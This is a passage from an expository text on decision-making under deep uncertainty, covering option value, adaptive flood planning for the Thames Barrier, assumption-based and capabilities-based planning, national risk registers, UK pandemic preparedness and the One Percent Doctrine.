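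Supporters of a fixed limit have another reason for it when the danger is a global catastrophe. If runaway warming were about to make the planet uninhabitable and nothing could stop it, every option would have a regret of zero, because no option would do better than another, but the outcome would still be a catastrophe. Defenders of using regret reply that decision-makers don't want to look foolish afterwards for having missed a better option. That is a reasonable concern for a water company, but it matters much less than survival.

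Mogensen and Thorstad leave the question open. Approval voting may be better than choosing a single favourite, but other voting systems might be better still, and some of them don't need a limit. Experience can't settle the question yet either, because planners have mostly used these methods for decisions whose results will take decades to appear. Studies of the tools have so far looked at how people use them and what they think of them, not whether the plans turned out well.

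### Info-gap theory

*Info-gap decision theory*, which the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed, is another way to find plans that are good enough without using probabilities. Pei and colleagues say it needs a model, a set of performance requirements and a description of the uncertainty. You start from a best estimate and ask, for each plan, how wrong the estimate could be before the plan stops meeting the requirements. You then choose the plan that can tolerate the largest error.

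Suppose the town's best estimate of the rise in sea level is 50 centimetres. The low dike is acceptable up to 80 centimetres, so it can tolerate an error of 30. The high dike is acceptable only if the rise is at least 40, so it can tolerate an error of only 10. A town using info-gap theory would therefore choose the low dike. If the best estimate is 90 centimetres, the low dike is unacceptable even if the estimate is exactly right, while the high one can tolerate an error of 50.

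The method starts from a best estimate, so analysts don't have to choose a range of futures, and the result is the same whether or not anyone also considers a rise of 2 metres. Under deep uncertainty that estimate may be very poor, and a plan that tolerates errors of 30 centimetres around the wrong number may not be robust. Robust Decision Making doesn't need a central estimate, but its scores depend on how the analysts choose the futures.

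Info-gap theory works well for the town if the engineers agree on a central estimate and doubt only how accurate it is. If they have two ice models with very different estimates, they can run the calculation from each. If both results favour the same dike, the council can build it. If the results differ, as they do here for 50 and 90 centimetres, the choice of dike still depends on which model the council uses, and it would do better to look for a plan it can change later.

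## Deciding what to do now and what to leave until more is known

A plan that the council can change later is better than a fixed one only if the council learns something useful in the meantime and still has time to act on it. Economists call the value of keeping a choice open *option value*. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher described it in 1974 for decisions about developing wild land, and Claude Henry independently reached a similar result that year. They showed that a cost-benefit analysis makes development look too attractive if it considers only average future benefits, because it leaves out the chance to learn more before deciding.

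In *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied the idea to business. The option to postpone building a factory is valuable, and a company loses it by building. A factory that would only just cover its costs is therefore not worth building yet. The same is true of public projects. The break-even test compares acting now with never acting, so a measure can pass it and still be worth postponing.

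### Permitting something that may do permanent harm

Suppose a government has to decide whether to permit a new industrial chemical. It would bring benefits of 50 in each of two periods, but there is a 10 per cent chance that using it at all would cause an irreversible loss of 800. Permitting it now is worth, on average,

2 × 50 − 0.1 × 800 = 20

so the chemical passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. But suppose laboratory tests during the first period would show for certain whether it is dangerous. The government could hold back, give up the first 50, and permit the chemical only if it turned out to be safe. That is worth

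0.9 × 50 = 45

and holding back is the better choice.

If the danger would show up only through widespread use, the government learns nothing by waiting. In the second period it would face the same 10 per cent risk with half the benefits already gone. Permitting the chemical then would bring an expected loss of 30 (50 − 80), so the government would never permit it. Waiting therefore yields no benefit, and permitting the chemical now is better. A government that keeps a product off the market should therefore make sure that somebody is testing it.

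Most tests are imperfect. Suppose the tests never raise a false alarm and have a chance *r* of detecting a real danger. Holding back is then worth 45 − 75(1 − *r*), which is more than 20 only if *r* is above two-thirds. A government that expects weaker tests would do better, on average, to permit the chemical at once.

The prospect of learning also lowers the risk that a government should accept today. A government that can learn nothing more should permit the chemical if the chance of harm is below 12.5 per cent, but if perfect tests are on the way, it should permit the chemical now only if that chance is below about 6.7 per cent.

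All this depends on the harm being permanent. If the government could withdraw a dangerous chemical after one period and repair the damage for 100, permitting it now would be worth 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × (50 − 100), or 85, compared with 45 for holding back. In that case the best policy is to try it and see. (A later section applies this reasoning to delays in adopting AI.)

### Building protection before or after a warning

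Suppose a town can build a sea wall for 60. There is a 10 per cent chance that the sea will rise fast enough to cause a flood that costs 800, and the wall would prevent it. Without the wall, the expected loss is 80, so building it passes the break-even test. But the council could also watch the tide gauges and build the wall, at the same cost, only if they showed the sea rising that fast.

Let *q* be the chance that, if the danger is real, the warning comes early enough for the town to finish the wall. Waiting then costs, on average,

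0.1 × [60*q* + 800(1 − *q*)] = 80 − 74*q*

This is less than 60 if *q* is above about 27 per cent. If a timely warning were certain, waiting would cost only 6 on average, because nine times in ten the council would never have to build.

The threshold is low enough that waiting can be better on average even if a warning would probably come too late. But the council may care more about the worst case than the average. If *q* is 30 per cent, waiting costs about 58 on average and leaves a 7 per cent chance of losing 800. Building now costs 60 and removes that risk, and many councils would gladly pay the extra 2.

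False alarms also make waiting less attractive. If the gauges have a 20 per cent chance of giving a warning when there is no danger, the council will sometimes build a wall it doesn't need, and *q* has to be above about 42 per cent for waiting to be the better choice.

*q* depends on lead time as well as on the quality of the gauges. Suppose that, if the danger is real, the first clear warning is equally likely to come at any time in the forty years before the flood. If the wall takes ten years to plan and build, *q* is 75 per cent and waiting costs about 25. If it takes thirty years, and the science and the danger are unchanged, *q* is 25 per cent and waiting costs about 62, so the council should build now.

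The council can also pay to shorten the lead time. Suppose it spends 5 on buying the land and completing the design, which cuts the time needed after a warning from thirty years to fifteen. That raises *q* to 62.5 per cent, and the average total cost, including the 5, falls to about 39. This is much cheaper than either building now or simply waiting. People arguing over whether to act or wait often overlook such preparations.

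### Permanent harm and sunk costs

"Irreversible" means different things in these two examples. The government can't undo the damage from the chemical, and the town can't get its money back from the wall. Irreversible harm is a reason to hold back from the dangerous activity, while costs that can't be recovered are a reason to wait before paying for protection.

In many decisions, acting and waiting both have consequences that can't be undone. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, which favours cutting emissions early. But a government that closes power stations and builds new ones can't recover the money if warming turns out to be mild, which favours waiting. Someone can make irreversibility seem to support either choice by mentioning only one of these consequences.

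Whether to act now or wait depends largely on how quickly people can learn and how quickly they can act. A minister who wants to wait for better evidence should be able to say what that evidence would be, when it is likely to arrive, and whether there would still be enough time to act.

### When learning justifies less caution

If the harm is permanent, the prospect of learning more always calls for extra caution today in an all-or-nothing choice like the one about the chemical. But Larry Epstein showed in 1980 that when people can choose *how much* of a risky activity to allow, that prospect can lead them to allow either more or less of it today.

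Suppose local factories release a pollutant into a lake over two periods, and none of it ever leaves. The lake can absorb a total of either 100 or 200 tonnes, with equal probability, and beyond that limit it collapses permanently. Each extra tonne in a given period benefits the factories a little less than the one before. If nobody will ever learn the limit, and the town insists on avoiding a collapse, the town must keep the total to 100 tonnes and does best by allowing 50 in each period.

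If scientists will discover the limit before the second period, the town can allow more pollution in the first. With *γ* at 1, so that each doubling of pollution brings the same extra benefit, the best amount for the first period is about 61 tonnes. That leaves the factories 39 tonnes for the second period if the limit is 100, and 139 if it is 200. Because they can expect more room later, the town has less reason to save room now. The lake never collapses under either plan.

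Christian Gollier, Bruno Jullien and Nicolas Treich studied a more general version in *Scientific progress and irreversibility* (2000). In their model, if *γ* is constant, the prospect of learning calls for more caution today when *γ* is below 1 and less when it is above 1. Economists' estimates of *γ* fall on both sides of 1, as the earlier discussion of Jones's model showed. The expectation that scientists will know more in ten years therefore doesn't justify a stricter limit by itself. A government also has to work out how today's choice affects what it could do with the new knowledge.

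### Setting a trigger

An *adaptive plan* fixes some actions now and sets out in advance what evidence will start, stop or change the others. A *trigger* is an observable value or event, named in advance, at which the plan requires a decision or action. To choose a trigger, planners start from the point at which the present defences would stop being good enough and work backwards by the lead time, which is the time needed to put a response in place.

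Suppose the coastal town's dike is acceptable until the sea has risen by 80 centimetres, and raising it takes fifteen years. If the sea rises by 1 centimetre a year, the council has to decide when the rise reaches 65 centimetres. If it rises by 2 centimetres a year, the council has to decide at 50.

If the council sets the trigger at 65 and the sea rises at the faster rate, the dike will be too low for seven and a half years before the work is finished. With a 1 in 50 chance each year of a €400 million flood, the expected loss in that time is about €60 million. If the council sets the trigger at 50 and the sea rises slowly, it will finish the work fifteen years early. With a building cost of €40 million and a discount rate of 2 per cent, that wastes about €10 million. The earlier trigger is better on average if the chance of the faster rise is at least 15 per cent.

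The council could do better still by watching the rate of rise as well as the level. It would then need enough readings to tell a lasting change in the rate from a few unusual years.

### London's adaptive plan

The Thames Barrier, a row of steel gates across the river in east London, opened in 1984 and shuts out storm surges from the North Sea. Its engineers expected it to last until 2030. In 2002 the Environment Agency, the public body that manages flood risk in England, began to plan what should happen next. In 2012 it published Thames Estuary 2100, a plan for the barrier and more than 300 kilometres of walls and banks.

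Climate models left out some of the ways ice sheets can break up, so the planners didn't rely on them for the full range of possible water levels. Their central estimate was that extreme water levels would rise 90 centimetres by 2100. Their worst case was at first a rise of 4.2 metres, which they later reduced to 2.7.

They then worked out how large a rise different measures could cope with and arranged the measures into *pathways*, sequences in which planners bring in the next measure before the existing defences reach their limit. On one pathway, defence owners raise the smaller defences after a rise of 20 to 30 centimetres. At 60 to 70 centimetres, operators start turning the barrier's gates further than usual, so that they hold back higher water. At 80 to 90 centimetres, engineers improve the barrier. This pathway can cope with about 2.3 metres, while another ends with a new barrage that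 could cope with 4.2 metres.

The pathways are the same until the rise passes 50 centimetres, and even after that planners can switch cheaply between some of them. So the planners didn't have to know in 2012 which one London would need. When they reduced their worst-case estimate from 4.2 metres to 2.7, the work planned for the next few decades stayed the same.

London had a good starting position. The barrier already protected the centre against a surge with a 1 in 1,000 chance in any year, and repairing the existing defences cost little compared with the damage it would prevent. The planners estimated that even the minimum programme would bring £88 of benefits for every £1 spent. A city with weak defences, or with no cheap way to extend their life, might not be able to postpone decisions in this way.

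To decide when to move along a pathway, the Environment Agency tracks ten indicators, including sea level, river flows, the condition of the defences and the number of people living behind them. It reviews the indicators every five years and updates the whole plan every ten, according to its *Taking an adaptive approach*.

One of the clearest thresholds is how often the barrier closes. Operators close it when they expect a tide to overtop the walls upstream, so they will have to close it more often as the sea rises. If they close it too often, engineers can't maintain it properly and it may fail when London needs it. The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), a review of the plan's first decade, gives a limit of 50 closures a year on average. Raising the upstream walls lets higher tides pass up the river without flooding, which keeps the number of closures below that limit.

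The agency plans to start work on the walls before the barrier reaches its limit of 50 closures a year. It uses projections of ordinary high tides to estimate when closures will reach that limit, and sets the deadline for raising the walls accordingly. The plan fixes the heights of the walls, and only the dates change.

Tide gauge records are not yet enough to settle how fast those dates should move. At Southend, near the mouth of the estuary, the sea rose by an average of 1.4 millimetres a year between 1911 and 2018, but 3.6 millimetres a year between 1990 and 2018. For its review, the Environment Agency adopted the highest of the official British projections, a rise of 1.15 metres between 1990 and 2100. Only about 10 centimetres of that had happened by 2018, so the sea would have to rise by an average of nearly 13 millimetres a year for the rest of the century to reach the full figure.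 The agency found the recent rate comparable with the highest projection, but most of the acceleration in that projection is still to come.

### The 2023 revision

The first full update brought two important dates forward, as the Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* explains.

| Deadline | 2012 plan | 2023 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Raise defences downstream of the barrier | 2040 | 2040 |
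| Raise defences upstream of the barrier | 2065 | 2050 |
| Choose how to improve or replace the barrier | 2050 | 2040 |
| Have the improved or new barrier working | 2070 | 2070 |

The upstream walls have to be ready fifteen years earlier, mainly because the agency adopted a higher projection of sea-level rise and raised its estimate of present-day high tides. Both changes mean that the barrier would reach its limit of 50 closures sooner.

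Planners brought forward the decision about the barrier for a different reason. London still needs a working barrier by 2070, but they now allow thirty years instead of twenty between the decision and completion, to leave enough time for planning and approval. The Environment Agency also raised the time it allows for planning the downstream work from five years to between ten and fifteen. Both changes mean starting earlier, regardless of how much the sea rises.

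The 2012 plan favoured either improving the existing barrier or building a new one further downstream at Long Reach. The economic review for the 2023 update found that all the options had become much closer in their costs and benefits. The agency therefore kept every option open, including flood storage and a barrier at another site, and promised to reassess them by 2030. This is a sensible use of option value, since rejecting an option now would save little and might rule out the best one.

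### A barrier that may wear out sooner

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that the barrier might not last until 2070. According to Greenwich Wire's (2026) account of the story, senior Environment Agency officials had told ministers that it might need replacing between 2050 and 2060 because operators were closing the gates more often than expected. Rosanes adds in *London flood insurance rests on a barrier that may fail sooner* that the heavier use had made the structure deteriorate faster.

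If a replacement takes thirty years from decision to completion, as the 2023 dates imply, London would have to choose the replacement sometime between 2020 and 2030. The 2040 deadline would be at least ten years too late. The reassessment of options due by 2030 would be the last chance to decide, and it would be in time only if the barrier could last until 2060.

This is a press report of what officials believe, and the 2023 plan still gives 2070. An earlier press article, *Before the flood*, reposted on e-mc2.gr, gave a similar warning. It quotes the oceanographer Ivan Haigh as fairly confident that the barrier could last until 2050 or 2060, but only with fewer closures for river floods, better forecasts and, at some point, higher walls in London.

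The new concern is wear rather than a higher sea-level forecast. Xinhua's *Half million more people in Britain could face flooding risks this century* (2026) reports that a study by the Met Office and the University of Bristol projects a rise of 0.4 to 0.6 metres around Britain by 2100. That is about half the figure the agency uses for planning, though the two may not start from the same year. A planner who tracked only sea level could have concluded from the study that London had more time than expected, so the plan needs its other indicators, which include the barrier's closures and the condition of the defences.

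The same study includes a worst case in which unstable ice sheets raise the sea around Britain by more than 15 metres by 2300. None of the pathways in the original plan could cope with that, because they covered a rise of up to 4.2 metres and only until 2100.

### How adaptive plans fail

An indicator can respond too late to be useful. By 2021 the barrier had closed nearly 200 times in almost forty years, about five times a year, and the Environment Agency had found no statistically significant increase. Closures vary so much with the weather and tides that nearly half came in just three winters, including 50 in 2013–14. A trigger of 50 closures in any one year would have been reached in 2014, probably as a false alarm. Waiting for the long-run average to reach 50 would leave the agency no time to raise the walls.

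The agency therefore relies on projections of future tides, which give more warning. But people can dispute a projection more easily than a tide reading, so relying on projections brings back some of the disagreement the plan was meant to avoid. A reasonable compromise is to start the cheap preparations on the basis of projections, but require stronger evidence before the expensive work begins.

Officials can also see that a trigger has been reached and do nothing. The 1953 flood was a clear warning, but the barrier didn't open until 31 years later. In the article that e-mc2.gr reposted, the hydrologist Hannah Cloke cites that delay in criticising the present "wait-and-see attitude". Her criticism is fair if London does nothing before 2040, but less fair to the plan as written, which calls for higher walls, reserved land and detailed preparation in the meantime.

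Even a government that wants to act may depend on other people, and a trigger for raising a flood wall is little use if nobody has a duty to raise it. The Environment Agency maintains only 12 per cent of the estuary's fixed flood defences, or 39 per cent by length. Other organisations and landowners maintain the rest. Under an 1879 law, the agency can maintain neglected defences in London and charge their owners for the work. Elsewhere, it has no express power to make owners maintain their defences.

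Rewriting a trigger is a subtler way to avoid acting on it. An adaptive plan has to allow changes as people learn more, but officials who don't want to pay for a new barrier can also find reasons to extend the life of the old one. The Thames Barrier was once expected to last until 2030 and is now expected to last until 2070. That extension may have been entirely justified, but an outsider can't easily tell whether such a change was made for good technical reasons or to put off spending.

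It helps to publish the threshold and the reasoning behind it, as the agency did with its limit on closures and its wall heights. A government could go further and require an independent review before anyone postpones a deadline, while letting officials bring one forward freely. (AI companies that set their own safety thresholds face a similar problem, which a later section discusses.)

A plan to wait can also fail because the money is not available later. In the sea-wall example, suppose the council has only a 50 per cent chance of finding the money once a warning arrives. Waiting is then worthwhile only if the chance of a timely warning is above about 54 per cent, rather than 27 per cent. Doubling the later cost of the wall from 60 to 120 has much less effect, raising the threshold only from 27 to about 29 per cent, because the council would probably never have to build it.

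The same reassurance about price doesn't apply to London, because it will almost certainly need to improve or replace the barrier at some point. The Environment Agency's *Funding Thames Estuary 2100* puts the cost of the whole plan from 2023 to 2100 at about £16.2 billion, including the barrier's replacement. That is around 50 per cent more than the 2012 estimate, partly because of inflation and partly because the defences were deteriorating faster than expected. In its report on the August 2026 story, the engineering institution IET says a new barrier alone is expected to cost at least £20 billion.

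The government is investing at least £10.5 billion in flood defences across England up to 2036, according to the Environment Agency's *Better flood protection target exceeded*. A new barrier could therefore cost about twice that. If ministers put off arranging the funding until the decision is due, they may choose the cheapest option or delay again, whatever the indicators show.

Finally, early choices can rule out later ones. A new barrier can use a site only while nobody has built on it, so the agency's budget includes money to secure land for future defences. Greenwich Wire reports that the agency has also intervened in planning applications close to the present barrier. Between 2009 and the 2021 review, the population of the area that the plan protects grew by 14 per cent to 1.42 million, and the value of its homes rose by 61 per cent to £321 billion. A failure of the barrier would now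 do much more damage than when the planners first compared their options, and moving people out of the lowest areas would be harder.

The barrier itself is another example. Engineers built it to keep out the sea, but in recent decades operators have also used it to reduce river flooding in west London, by closing it before the tide comes in to leave more room for the river water. Each of these closures helps people upstream now but wears the gates further. The Environment Agency warns that if this continues, the barrier won't stay reliable enough against the sea through to 2070. It plans to change how it operates the barrier in 2035, and communities that depend on these closures will need some other protection by then.

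## How security and emergency planners prepare for unlikely threats

Security and emergency planners rarely expect to agree on the probability of a threat. A defence ministry cannot measure an enemy's intentions the way flood engineers can measure sea levels, and the enemy may see what the ministry is preparing for and do something else. Planners' methods are therefore mostly meant to keep a plan from depending on one set of assumptions about the future, though officials can use them and still produce a plan that does.

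### Finding the assumptions that hold up a plan

Dewar, in *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002), describes a way to check a plan that already exists. According to RAND's *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, its researchers developed the method mainly to help the US Army with medium- and long-term planning. It has five steps, and a town that intends to raise its dike in 2040 could follow them like this:

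1. List the assumptions behind the plan. The town assumes that the sea will rise by less than 80 centimetres before the work is finished, that nobody will build on the strip of land behind the dike, and that the national government will pay half the cost. The council may never have written down the last two.
2. Pick out the assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable. The Lateral Lens' *Assumption-Based Planning*, a newsletter's summary of the method, explains that an assumption is *load-bearing* if the plan would have to change significantly without it. It is *vulnerable* if some plausible event could make it false during the life of the plan. The town also assumes that the moon will go on causing tides, which is load-bearing but not vulnerable.
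3. Choose *signposts*, events or measurements that would show an assumption weakening. A planning application for the strip of land is one. A cut in the flood grant of a neighbouring town is another.
4. Take *shaping actions*, which make an assumption more likely to hold. The council could buy the strip.
5. Take *hedging actions*, which prepare for the assumption to fail. The council could start a reserve fund in case the grant never comes, and draw up an evacuation plan in case the water rises too soon.

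A signpost is weaker than a trigger because it prompts planners to reassess but doesn't commit them to any action. The council can turn a signpost into a trigger by deciding in advance what it will do when the signpost appears.

Unlike Robust Decision Making, the method needs no computer model, so a small organisation can use it in an afternoon. Dewar acknowledges that the analysis doesn't depend mainly on how likely a plan is to succeed. The method is weakest at step 1, because people find it hardest to list the assumptions they all share, and an unlisted assumption gets no signpost or hedge.

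### Preparing for many possible opponents

In the 1990s the United States planned its forces largely around two regional wars, usually one against Iraq and one against North Korea. Analysts tested forces against a *point scenario* for each war, a single detailed story with every circumstance fixed. The National Academies' *Naval Analytical Capabilities* (2005) criticizes the reliance on these scenarios more than planning around threats as such. If the scenario includes two weeks' warning and a friendly port, a unit that can arrive in three days without a port looks like a waste of money.

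The Pentagon's defence review of September 2001 shifted planners' starting point from who an opponent would be and where the war would happen to how the opponent might fight. One of its six goals, as listed by Bennett, Davis and colleagues (2003), was to get forces into distant regions and keep them supplied there while an enemy tried to keep them out. Several countries might try to keep US forces out, and the United States could prepare for that without guessing which one would.

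This approach is called *capabilities-based planning*. The main text on it is Davis's *Analytic Architecture for Capabilities-Based Planning, Mission-System Analysis, and Transformation* (2002). Planners begin with a type of operation, such as halting an armoured invasion. They then vary circumstances such as the length of the warning, the size of the attacking army, and whether allies open their bases. For each possible force, they record under which circumstances it succeeds and under which it fails. Finally, they compare forces that cost the same, because almost any weapon would be useful in some imaginable war.

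Davis included that last step in the definition, which calls for "an economic framework that necessitates choice". The step is easy to neglect. When a military plans against a named enemy, treasury officials can check its request against that enemy's forces, for example by asking how many tanks North Korea has. It is harder for them to refuse a general who asks for the ability to defeat any modern army. The National Academies consider it obvious that planners using this approach should still examine a range of specific threats.

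### One entry in a national risk register

Civil emergency planners cover a wider range of dangers, and many governments sort them in a register. The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), published on 14 July, is the public version of a fuller internal assessment. It covers 95 risks, from heatwaves to attacks on satellites, according to *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (UK Government, 2026).

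For each risk, officials write a *reasonable worst-case scenario*, the worst plausible version after excluding highly unlikely extremes. They then score the scenario from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for impact. One example is Risk 56, a pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen.

In the scenario, up to half the population falls ill. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Pandemic preparedness strategy* puts the consequences in the 2025 register at 1.34 million people in hospital and 840,000 deaths. Both figures can be reconstructed from an earlier Cabinet Office edition of the register, which assumed that 4 per cent of people with symptoms would need hospital care and 2.5 per cent would die. Half the population is about 33.5 million people. The scenario is "unmitigated", so it excludes any government action to slow the disease.

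Officials put the chance of a catastrophic pandemic within five years at 5 to 25 per cent, which scores 4 for likelihood. If the chance is the same every year, that is about 1 to 6 per cent a year. For terrorism and other malicious acts, they look only two years ahead because such threats change faster. They judge impact under seven headings, including human welfare, essential services and the economy, and the pandemic scores 5, or catastrophic.

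Multiplying the 2025 death toll by that chance gives an expected loss of 42,000 to 210,000 lives over five years. The register plots the two scores on a grid instead of ranking risks by expected loss, and the grid's top row has no upper limit. The 2026 edition puts a failure of the water supply in the same box as the pandemic.

The *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA)* (2026) from the UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) applies a similar method to health alone. Its scale for deaths reaches its top score of 5 at 5,001, so an outbreak that killed 6,000 people would get the same score for deaths as one that killed 840,000. A grid like this can help a hospital choose which emergencies to rehearse. It is much less useful for deciding how much to spend on preventing the worst of them, because the differences that matter most all fall within the top score and the scenarios leave out the most extreme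 outcomes.

The agency's version adds a confidence rating to each score, a clear improvement because it separates a well-founded 4 from a guess. The agency also decided that its method wasn't suitable for an entirely hypothetical disease, although the national register does score one, under the World Health Organization's name "Disease X".

### What one pandemic scenario left unprepared

*Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024), the first report of the official Covid-19 inquiry, found that the UK had prepared for the wrong pandemic. In 2019, many people in Britain and abroad believed that the UK was among the countries best prepared for a pandemic.

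Britain's risk assessments of 2014, 2016 and 2019 contained two scenarios for human infectious disease. In the 2019 edition's scenarios, pandemic influenza would make 32.8 million people ill and kill 820,000, while any other new disease would make 2,000 people ill and kill 200. Planners had no scenario for a disease other than influenza that spread through the whole population. Covid-19 was such a disease, and it was later recorded on more than 200,000 British death certificates.

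In Dewar's terms, the plan's assumption that influenza could stand for every pandemic was load-bearing. It was also vulnerable, because two dangerous coronaviruses, SARS and MERS, had appeared since 2002. But the SARS outbreak had been small, so the health department used it as the model for all new diseases other than influenza, although its expert advisers had said they could not estimate likelihood or impact beyond an event of that kind. Hallett concludes that a coronavirus pandemic was foreseeable and rejects the claim that it was a "black swan", an event outside all reasonable expectation.

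The most serious gap was in testing people, tracing their contacts and isolating those infected. For the small outbreak, planners assumed that basic contact tracing would be enough. For the influenza scenario, they assumed mass illness would occur and planned how to cope with it. Neither scenario required them to plan contact tracing on a national scale, so when Covid-19 arrived the UK had no system it could expand quickly.

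Officials hadn't assessed the side effects of lockdowns in advance either. British output fell by 25 per cent between February and April 2020, partly because of the lockdown. In 2022 a government board described the lack of an assessment as a significant gap. Risk assessments from 2008 to 2019 repeatedly stated that a national plan for SARS existed. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry asked to see the plan, never received one, and isn't satisfied that there ever was one. The inquiry's *Statement by the Chair on the Module 1 Report* (2024) records that the government never properly tested its 2011 influenza strategy and eventually abandoned it.

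Katharine Hammond, who ran the government's emergency planning secretariat from 2016 to 2020, told the inquiry that nobody can plan for everything. Planners used scenarios to work out which capabilities the country needed, and relied on adapting those capabilities quickly. She also said her staff didn't have the capacity to work through several pandemic scenarios.

This is the reasoning behind capabilities-based planning, and I think it is sound but incomplete. It failed here because the list of capabilities came from a single scenario. Planners would have put mass testing on the list if they had also considered a scenario with a different incubation period, or one in which people could stop the spread. They could have done this without writing a separate plan for every microbe.

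More scenarios would not have been enough without a change in doctrine. Even for influenza, planners gave too little thought to prevention. England's chief medical officer, Chris Whitty, only partly agreed with this criticism, because a country also needs a practical plan for when containment fails. Both points can be right. The UK had a version of that plan but hardly any plan for prevention.

Hallett recommends that planners move from single worst cases to a range of scenarios, and give less weight to likelihood. Officials often can't estimate likelihood well, but they should be careful about giving it less weight, because if they ignored it they would have no way to reject alarming scenarios that are unfounded.

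The government has acted on some of this. Its strategy now covers five routes by which a disease might spread, and the Health Security Agency assesses influenza and coronavirus pandemics separately. The UK Government (2025) also reports that a single committee of ministers now oversees longer-term resilience. However, the pandemic entry in the 2026 register still has only one scenario, in which half the population falls ill. The guide adds that the share could be higher or lower, but this gives hospitals little to plan with.

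### Treating one per cent as a certainty

British planners gave too little thought to a danger outside their scenario. The American government after 11 September 2001 made nearly the opposite mistake.

In November 2001 the CIA director, George Tenet, briefed Vice President Dick Cheney and the national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, about a meeting in Kandahar between Osama bin Laden and Pakistani nuclear scientists shortly before the September 11 attacks. According to the journalist Ron Suskind, reading from his book in PBS NewsHour's *The One Percent Doctrine*, Cheney replied that even if there was only a 1 per cent chance of such scientists helping al-Qaeda to get a nuclear bomb, the government had to respond as though it were "a certainty". In The American Prospect's *Doctrinal Errors*, Suskind adds that Cheney had just been looking for a new way to think about "a low probability,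 high impact event".

Cheney's argument is partly right. He said that the matter wasn't about finding a preponderance of evidence, and a government that waited until a nuclear plot was more likely than not would act far too late. A 1 per cent chance of losing a city justifies a great deal of investigation, diplomacy and guarding of nuclear material.

A small chance of catastrophe doesn't justify acting as if it were certain. Suppose an attack would cost $1 trillion and an operation would certainly prevent it. If the chance of attack is 1 per cent, the operation is worth up to $10 billion on average. Under Cheney's rule, which treats that chance as a certainty, it is worth up to $1 trillion. A government that faced a hundred unrelated threats of this kind would spend up to that much on each, although on average only one would be real.

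Suskind argues that the doctrine guided the policies that led to the Iraq war, according to WBUR's *Behind Bush's War On Terror* (2006). In *Worst-Case Scenarios*, a London Review of Books review of a book by Sunstein, the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron suggests that some officials lied about being sure that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction, while others sincerely thought it possible. He guesses that the sincere ones would have put the chance at around one in three or one in five. Under the doctrine, any chance above one in a hundred was enough to act on, so they had no reason to refine the estimate first.

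The doctrine also gave officials no reason to compare the threat from Iraq's suspected weapons of mass destruction with the risks of an invasion. Iraq turned out to have no such weapons. Waldron wrote in 2008 that the war had led to tens or hundreds of thousands of Iraqi deaths, sectarian violence, and an occupation that left the United States unable to use force elsewhere. Before the war, an honest analyst would surely have put the chance of something like this well above 1 per cent. If officials had applied the doctrine to that danger too, they would have had to treat it as certain, and the doctrine would have forbidden the war it was supposed to justify. This is the same incoherence objection that applies to strong precaution.

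It is less clear how far the doctrine governed policy. Suskind is the source for Cheney's words, and Waldron thinks many officials wanted the war for other reasons, chiefly to make an example of a regime that had defied the United States. Washington Monthly's *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006) points out that the Bush administration didn't respond to every 1 per cent threat as if it were certain. If officials apply a rule only to the threats they choose, they are using it to justify decisions they have reached in some other way.

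### An ocean current as a security threat

Climate scientists have traditionally reported the likely range of outcomes, while military planners ask what could go badly wrong. Both approaches are relevant to the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation, the system of currents whose shutdown McInerney and colleagues added to their economic model. It carries warm surface water north, where the water cools, sinks and flows back south at depth. Rain and melting ice make the northern surface water fresher and lighter, so less of it sinks. The weaker current then brings less salt north, which weakens it further. Past some threshold it might shut down.

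The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, uses two scales to describe uncertainty. Likelihood terms stand for probabilities, so "very unlikely" means less than 10 per cent. Confidence terms describe how much evidence there is and how well it agrees. The panel's 2019 report on the oceans called a collapse of the Atlantic overturning circulation this century very unlikely, with medium confidence. Its main 2021 report gave no probability for a collapse. It expressed only medium confidence that the circulation would not collapse abruptly before 2100, though it said the circulation would very likely weaken.

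The 2021 report also defined a class of *low-likelihood, high-impact outcomes*, whose probability is low or not well known. A minister who hears only "low likelihood" may think scientists have measured the chance and found it small, when they may be unable to measure it. For these outcomes the panel often describes a physically consistent storyline instead of giving odds, much as emergency planners write a reasonable worst case.

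The 2021 report is still the IPCC's latest full assessment, and newer research hasn't settled the matter. Peter and Susanne Ditlevsen estimated in 2023 that a collapse was most likely around the middle of this century, a result that many oceanographers dispute. In 2025, Baker and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the circulation weakened but didn't fully collapse this century in 34 climate models, even under extreme conditions. Later that year, Drijfhout and colleagues looked at the few models that run well past 2100. The northern part of the circulation eventually shut down in 70 per cent of high-emission runs and 25 per cent of low-emission runs. These shares of model runs aren't probabilities, for the same reason that counting the futures in which a dike fails doesn't give the chance that it will fail.

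In 2025 Iceland's National Security Council took up a possible collapse of the Atlantic current system as a threat to the country's security. The climate minister, Jóhann Páll Jóhannsson, told Reuters that November that the council had never before considered a specific climate phenomenon as a potential existential threat. The decision put ministries on alert and had them coordinate a response. The government began to examine the risks to energy, food supplies, infrastructure and shipping, and to work on a disaster preparedness policy. These early steps commit Iceland to research and planning, but not to building anything.

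That seems about right for the evidence. Iceland emits too little carbon dioxide to prevent a collapse, so in Dewar's terms it has hardly any shaping actions and has to rely on signposts and hedges. The signposts are poor because instruments have measured the circulation continuously only since 2004, too short a time to separate a lasting decline from natural swings. Hedging is also awkward, because most climate plans prepare for a warmer country and a collapse would make Iceland colder. Food reserves, spare energy and ports that can cope with ice would be useful in more of the possible futures than a plan designed only for warming or only for cooling, and officials can study them without first deciding which scientists are right.

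### Wildavsky's case for general resilience

Spare energy and food would also help Iceland after a volcanic eruption or a war that stopped shipping. The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky thought governments should rely much more on such capacity. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), he distinguished *anticipation*, predicting and preventing particular dangers, from *resilience*, the ability to cope with a danger once it appears and recover from it.

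He argues that people can imagine far more dangers than will ever happen, and they usually can't tell which ones will. Money spent on preventing the wrong ones is wasted. Wealth, knowledge and good organisation can help against any danger, including those nobody has imagined. Societies also discover many dangers only through trial and error, so a rule that forbids any trial until someone has proved it safe removes a source of safety along with the risk.

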